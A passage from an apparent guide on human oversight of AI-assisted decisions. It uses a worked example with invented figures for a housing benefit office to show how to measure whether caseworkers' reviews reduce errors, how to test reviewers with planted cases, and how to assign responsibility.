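5. With what remedy for the affected person? An applicant can ask for an explanation, complain to the supervising authority, or bring a discrimination claim. By the time any of these succeeds, someone else will probably have the job.

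## How an organisation can analyse its own process: a worked example

The AI Act requires employers to assign competent overseers, but it does not explain how to find out whether those overseers help. An organisation can work this out with a map of the people involved, some arithmetic and a few tests.

Suppose the housing benefit office described at the beginning handles 10,000 claims a month. Its software now recommends paying or refusing each claim, and 6% of the recommendations, or 600 a month, are wrong. All figures about this office are invented, and a real office would need to use its own.

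### Step 1: Map every person and what the AI changes for them

The simplest way to start is to follow one claim from the day it arrives until the last letter goes out. An observer sits with each person who handles the claim and watches what they do, because the written procedure may include a check that nobody has time for. The observer then does the same with a claim that went wrong. At each desk, the observer asks the five questions from the cases above.

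| Person | What the AI changes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller at the provider | Marks old claims as sound or unsound to train the software | Passes on old mistakes and never hears about them |
| Caseworker | Checks a recommendation instead of working out the claim | Follows wrong recommendations and loses practice |
| Team leader | Has more decisions to approve each day | Signs without reading |
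| Analyst | Follows figures for all claims | Sees that refusals have risen but not why |
| Appeals officer | Has to reconstruct a decision that software influenced | Cannot find out what the caseworker saw |
| Claimant | Gets an answer sooner | Loses rent money and does not know what to dispute |
| Adviser at a tenants' charity | Helps people with refusals they don't understand | Sees the same error repeatedly but has nobody to tell |

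The documentation template that Gaube and colleagues developed from the Dagstuhl seminar starts similarly, with a part that covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it or are affected by it, and the organisation around them. But when the researchers filled it in for a company that scores video interviews, they described only the hiring manager under "people". The applicants appear elsewhere, as a source of videos and as a group at risk of discrimination. An office that uses the template should give claimants their own entry.

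Two employees could probably map this office in a week. They need help from people who know the claims, the software and the law, since no one person is likely to know all three.

### Step 2: Decide whether a reviewer adds anything

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the survey mentioned at the beginning, is a good reason not to assume that review helps. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

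Two tasks from one of these studies show that how well a person and an AI do together depends heavily on the person's own ability. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When they had to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The other experiments generally fit this pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

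Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an analysis of generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives both sets of results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of around 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

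| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the problem did not disappear with newer AI. However, only 171 of the newer results include how the AI performed on its own, which the second comparison requires. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

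The benefits office cannot tell from an average over very different experiments whether its own caseworkers help. It needs to measure how often the software is right alone, how often caseworkers are right without seeing the recommendation, and how often they are right with it. Many organisations measure at most the last of these.

The experiments give some hints about how to improve the combination. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the human and the AI did different parts of the task, but the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion.

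Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten studies. When people got explanations from the AI but not this feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the margin of error includes zero. People may need to find out when an explanation was wrong before explanations become useful. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this promising idea still needs testing, which the office could do cheaply.

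### The errors left after review

The office can estimate what its reviewers achieve from four numbers: the number of claims *N*, the AI's error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*. The software gets *Ne* claims wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of these, which leaves *Ne*(1 − *d*). The software gets the other *N*(1 − *e*) claims right, but reviewers spoil a share *f* of them. Adding the two gives

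*errors left* = *N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

This assumes that reviewers properly correct every error they detect, but a caseworker may notice that a refusal is wrong and then pay the wrong amount.

Suppose caseworkers spend six minutes on every claim, correct 40% of the software's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct recommendations. Of the 600 errors, 360 remain, and the caseworkers add 188 new ones, leaving 548. If they wrongly change 3% instead, they add 282 and leave 642, so the office would have made fewer errors without the review. The review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when *f* = *de*/(1 − *e*), which is 2.55% here.

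Six minutes per claim adds up to 1,000 hours a month. Even in the better case, the office spends about 19 hours for each error it removes.

Now suppose caseworkers review only the 2,000 riskiest claims, for 12 minutes each. These are the claims where the software is most likely to be wrong, perhaps because the payslips conflict or the claimant is self-employed, not the claims where the claimant is most likely to be cheating. They contain 360 of the 600 errors. With more time for each claim, caseworkers correct 60% of the errors and still wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations. That leaves 144 errors in the reviewed claims and adds about 33. With the 240 errors in the claims nobody reviews, the total is about 417, for 400 hours of work.

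Most of the gain comes from concentrating on claims where errors are common. The software is wrong in 18% of the riskiest claims, so caseworkers could wrongly change up to 13% of its correct recommendations there before they introduced more errors than they fixed. But the office has to be able to find these claims. If it picked 2,000 at random, they would contain only 120 errors, and about 566 errors would remain in total after the checks.

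### Which errors remain, and who notices them

If half of the 417 remaining errors are wrongful refusals, about 208 households a month lose money they are entitled to. If 10% of those households appeal, and every appeal succeeds, appeals reveal only about 21 errors. A manager who counts successful appeals would see 21 mistakes in 10,000 claims and think the process was working very well.

The total number of errors also doesn't show who is affected by them. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,500 claims and paying 8,500, and is wrong in 300 of each. Caseworkers who review every claim correct 120 of the wrongful refusals. But they also wrongly refuse 2% of the 8,200 claims that the software was right to pay, which adds 164 wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals therefore rise from 300 to 344, even though the total number of errors falls.

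The office could instead review all 1,500 recommended refusals, plus the 500 payments most likely to be wrong. If those 500 payments contain 60 errors, the caseworkers again review 2,000 claims containing 360 errors. The review takes the same hours and leaves the same number of errors as before, but only about 129 households wrongly lose their benefit.

| Plan (invented figures) | Hours a month | Errors left | Wrongful refusals among them |
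|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Every claim, 6 minutes each | 1,000 | 548 | 344 |
| 2,000 riskiest claims, 12 minutes each | 400 | 417 | 208 |
| 1,500 refusals and 500 risky payments, 12 minutes each | 400 | 417 | 129 |

The last plan is the best for claimants because nobody loses a benefit without a person looking at the claim. That also matters under the rules on automated decisions. However, 8,000 payments go out unchecked, including 240 that are wrong. The office has to decide how it will treat people it has overpaid, and Robodebt shows how badly that can go. The remaining steps assume that the office chooses this plan.

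### Step 3: Set authority, time and incentives

Overseers need authority, knowledge and the right motive, as the EDPS's examples showed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) also requires that overseers control their own actions, which exhaustion can prevent. Most of these conditions depend on the employer.

A caseworker should be able to pay a claim that the AI recommends refusing without asking her team leader. Rejecting a recommendation should also take the same effort as accepting it. If she can accept a refusal with one click but has to write three paragraphs to reject it, the office is encouraging her to agree just to save time. It could ask for one sentence of reasons either way, which would also help the appeals officer.

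The plan needs 400 hours of review a month. If each caseworker has 100 hours for this work, the office needs four caseworkers. When one is ill, the other three can either cut each review to nine minutes or leave 500 claims waiting. The office should decide in advance which it prefers, since tired people with a growing queue will usually shorten the reviews. It could make provisional payments to claimants who wait too long, though it would not get all of that money back.

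Managers shouldn't set a target for how often caseworkers agree with the software, because it could take away their discretion, as the target reported at naviHealth would have. A target for overrides would be just as bad, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations. The team's results in the tests described below are a better measure.

Caseworkers also need protection when they disagree. The office could promise in writing that nobody will suffer for an override made in good faith, require managers who reverse an override to record why, and let caseworkers report problems directly to the analyst. These measures need few resources, but the office has to accept that some overrides will be wrong. The EDPS considers it essential that staff can override without fear of the consequences, but the evidence for this protection comes from failures such as the one at the Polish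 employment offices rather than from a trial.

Some managers would prefer to have a second person sign off every decision, which is known as the four-eyes principle. Suppose a second caseworker checks the first one's 2,000 decisions, is just as accurate, and makes unrelated mistakes. Errors would fall from 417 to about 347, and the extra checks would take another 400 hours. That is almost six hours for each error removed, compared with just over two for the first review. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two people in the same office tend to miss the same things, and the second may defer to the first. The EDPS notes that they can avoid influencing each other by deciding separately. An office with little time should reserve second reviews for claims where a mistake could lead to an eviction.

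### Step 4: Test the reviewers

The office would not learn much by asking caseworkers whether they catch the software's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that weren't visible. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden faults. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a fault but misread it.

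Many airports use a more reliable method called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners become less likely to report one when it appears. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. One whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take further training, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes.

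The benefits office can plant errors in a similar way:

1. Specialists take closed claims with a known right answer, change the names and attach a wrong recommendation.
2. The computer mixes these claims into the normal queue. Caseworkers know that tests happen, but not which claims are tests.
3. When a caseworker decides a planted claim, the computer stops the decision before any letter or payment goes out, and shows her the right answer.
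4. The analyst counts how many planted errors the team caught.

If the team catches 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to tell whether the plan is roughly on course. But a caseworker who catches 15 of 25 planted errors could have a true rate from about 40% to 80%, which is too wide a range for judging individuals. The office should therefore report results for the team and keep them out of appraisals, which would also address some of the concern about surveillance.

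The false override rate is harder to measure because it is low. Suppose caseworkers wrongly override 20 of 1,000 correct recommendations. Their true rate could be from about 1% to 3%. If they reviewed every claim, the office could not tell whether they were helping, because the break-even point of 2.55% lies within that range. In the 2,000 selected claims they break even at 13%, so the same uncertainty hardly matters. This is another reason to concentrate review where the software often fails.

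When caseworkers miss a planted error, the office should find out why. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need to have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the software counted one month's wages twice, perhaps the second payslip was missing from the file, or the caseworker did not see that both payslips had the same date, or she noticed and assumed that one was a bonus. The remedies are, respectively, a better file, a clearer screen and better training.

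Planted errors resemble mistakes somebody has already thought of. To find others, specialists should also decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The sample must also draw on the 8,000 payments that nobody reviews. The EDPS warns that sampling comes too late for people whose claims have already gone wrong and can miss problems in small groups. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, a sample of 200 would include only about ten of them, so the office should pick more.

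These tests take time. Reviewing 100 planted claims takes 20 hours, and preparing them might take another 50. Deciding 200 sampled claims from scratch, at half an hour each, takes 100 hours. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, describe tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive evaluations like these. A checklist may be enough for software that sorts the post, but for decisions about people's rent, the office needs the kind of proof that Green wanted agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm.

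Airports' use of planted threats shows that such tests are practical in routine work, but a hidden gun is a simpler target than a miscalculated income. It is still uncertain how much the tests would improve caseworkers' detection of errors, but they would at least give the organisation a measured figure to replace the invented 60%.

### Step 5: Plan for staff

The people who will review claims often know which ones the software is likely to get wrong, so the office should consult them before deciding what they will review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists tried overseeing an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn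 where the AI was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

Participants also wanted to know exactly what their role was, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to make a meaningful contribution, and to talk to other reviewers. They then designed screens on paper to support these needs. The workshops do not show whether reviewers would catch more errors if these needs were met. Each workshop had two sessions of two hours, so consulting 12 caseworkers in the same way would take a one-off total of 48 working hours.

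Consultation should continue after the software is introduced. The tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant never found out whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues call this "an oversight problem" rather than an interface problem. In the benefits office, the analyst could report each month which of the caseworkers' findings led to a change and explain why the others did not.

Training should include examples of the software's failures. The EDPS cites research on process control in which such exposure reduced automation bias, the tendency to trust a system blindly. Caseworkers should also learn which kind of error is worse. In a benefits office it is usually wrongly refusing a claim, while a bank looking for fraud may worry more about blocking honest customers.

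To keep their skills, caseworkers could decide 100 claims a month with the recommendation hidden. At half an hour each, this takes 50 hours a month. The office can also use these decisions to measure how accurate its staff are without AI, one of the three measurements from step 2. Bainbridge recommended regular practice more than 40 years ago, but the studies of endoscopists did not test whether practice prevents a loss of skill. If unaided accuracy falls from one year to the next, the office should schedule more practice.

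Finally, staff will want to know what happens to the time the software saves. If managers use all of it to cut jobs, nobody will be left to do the testing, and caseworkers will have good reason to keep quiet about claims the software handles well. The office should agree with staff representatives beforehand how much of it will go to reviews, practice and appeals.

### Step 6: Plan for claimants

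A claimant can often detect an error that the caseworker missed, but only if he knows what the office believes about him. A useful letter might read:

> We plan to refuse your claim. Software recommended this and a caseworker agreed. We calculated your March income as €2,400, from payslips dated 28 March and 31 March. The limit is €2,000. If our figure for your income is wrong, you can call us within ten days and we will correct it before we decide.

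If both payslips are for the same wages, he can see the mistake at once. He would have to guess at it from a letter that says only that his income is too high.

Suppose the office sends such a letter before each of its roughly 1,340 planned refusals, of which 129 are wrong. If 40% of the people facing a wrong refusal reply, along with 15% of the others, the office receives about 234 replies, which take 78 hours to handle at 20 minutes each. If every justified reply leads to a correction, 52 households keep their benefit, for about an hour and a half of work each. On these figures, the letter takes less staff time per corrected error than the caseworkers' review. It also delays decisions by ten days, which is hard on people who are waiting for money.

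The other 77 wrongly refused households can still appeal. If 10% do, the office finds about eight more errors. If an easier procedure raised this to 30%, the office would find about 23. To make appealing easier, it could accept appeals by phone, let a charity appeal on someone's behalf, and keep paying an existing benefit until it has decided. It would also receive more unfounded appeals, so it needs staff to handle them. The appeals officer should not be the caseworker who made the decision, and needs to see the recommendation as well as the documents.

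A fall from 21 successful appeals to eight might mean that the office makes fewer mistakes, or that fewer people know how to complain. Managers can tell which only by using the sample of real claims from step 4.

The office could also involve claimants earlier by inviting a few of them, with advisers from tenants' charities, to test the letters and discuss how many overpayments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal. That choice determines which claims the caseworkers review, and it is not a technical question. The office should pay participants for their time and include people whose claims it has refused, who may have noticed things that satisfied claimants missed.

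The EDPS also recommends involving affected people in design and telling them what changed because of their feedback. It argues that this reveals blind spots and builds trust, but it does not measure how many errors this prevents. The office can measure the effect itself by sending the new letter to a random half of claimants for two months and comparing how many errors come to light in each half. It should correct any error it finds in either half.

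### Step 7: Assign someone to act on the findings

The office now has test results, samples, caseworkers' reports and appeals. They are no use if everyone assumes someone else will deal with them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found the same risk with two formally designated overseers.

The later parts of the template help to prevent it. For each layer of oversight, the organisation writes down what the overseers are trying to achieve, which tools they have, what authority they hold and whom they report to. It then describes how they monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. For the benefits office, the last part might look like this:

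| | Caseworker (real-time) | Analyst (systemic) | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Each selected claim, with its documents | Test results, samples and appeals, monthly | Reports from staff, claimants and the analyst |
| Assess risk | Could this household lose its home? | Do several errors share a cause or affect one group? | Does the pattern break the law? |
| Decide | Pay, refuse or ask the claimant | Change which claims get a review, or stop the software | Allow the process to continue or not |
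| Intervene | Override the recommendation | Reopen similar claims and ask the provider for a fix | Order a stop and inform the authorities |

The researchers also applied the template to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it exposed gaps and dependencies, but they did not test whether organisations that use it cause less harm. Filling in the template takes perhaps a few days, and the office can leave out parts that don't apply.

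One senior manager should be responsible for the whole table, with a budget and the power to switch the software off. She should agree in advance what will happen in the most likely situations:

- If the team catches fewer than half of the planted errors, the office gives caseworkers more time or better files. Until a new test shows an improvement, they decide the kinds of claims they got wrong without a recommendation.
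- If three appeals in a month have the same cause, the analyst searches for every claim with that feature and reopens it, whether or not the claimant complained.
- If the provider updates the software, the office repeats its tests, because reviewers who used to reduce errors may start adding them once the software improves.

The manager may not want to publish bad results about her own process. Johann Laux proposes building distrust into oversight. As the EDPS summarises his principles, an organisation should justify its use of the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, limit what each supervisory body may do, publish test results, and accept that people can challenge it in court. The EDPS adds that this may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. An outside auditor could help, but would add to the cost.

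The monthly hours for the whole plan are as follows.

| Task (invented figures) | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 2,000 selected claims | 400 |
| Preparing and reviewing 100 planted errors | 70 |
| Deciding 200 sampled claims from scratch | 100 |
| Practice on 100 claims without AI | 50 |
| Answering claimants' replies before refusals | 78 |
| Meetings and follow-up | 40 |
| Total | 738 |

This is about a quarter less than the 1,000 hours needed to review every claim, and it would leave about 365 errors instead of 548. The total excludes appeals, reopened claims and the initial mapping and consultation. When the office falls behind, managers will be tempted to cut the tests and the practice first, because only the reviews and replies shorten the queue. The senior manager should therefore have to approve any such cut herself and record the reason.
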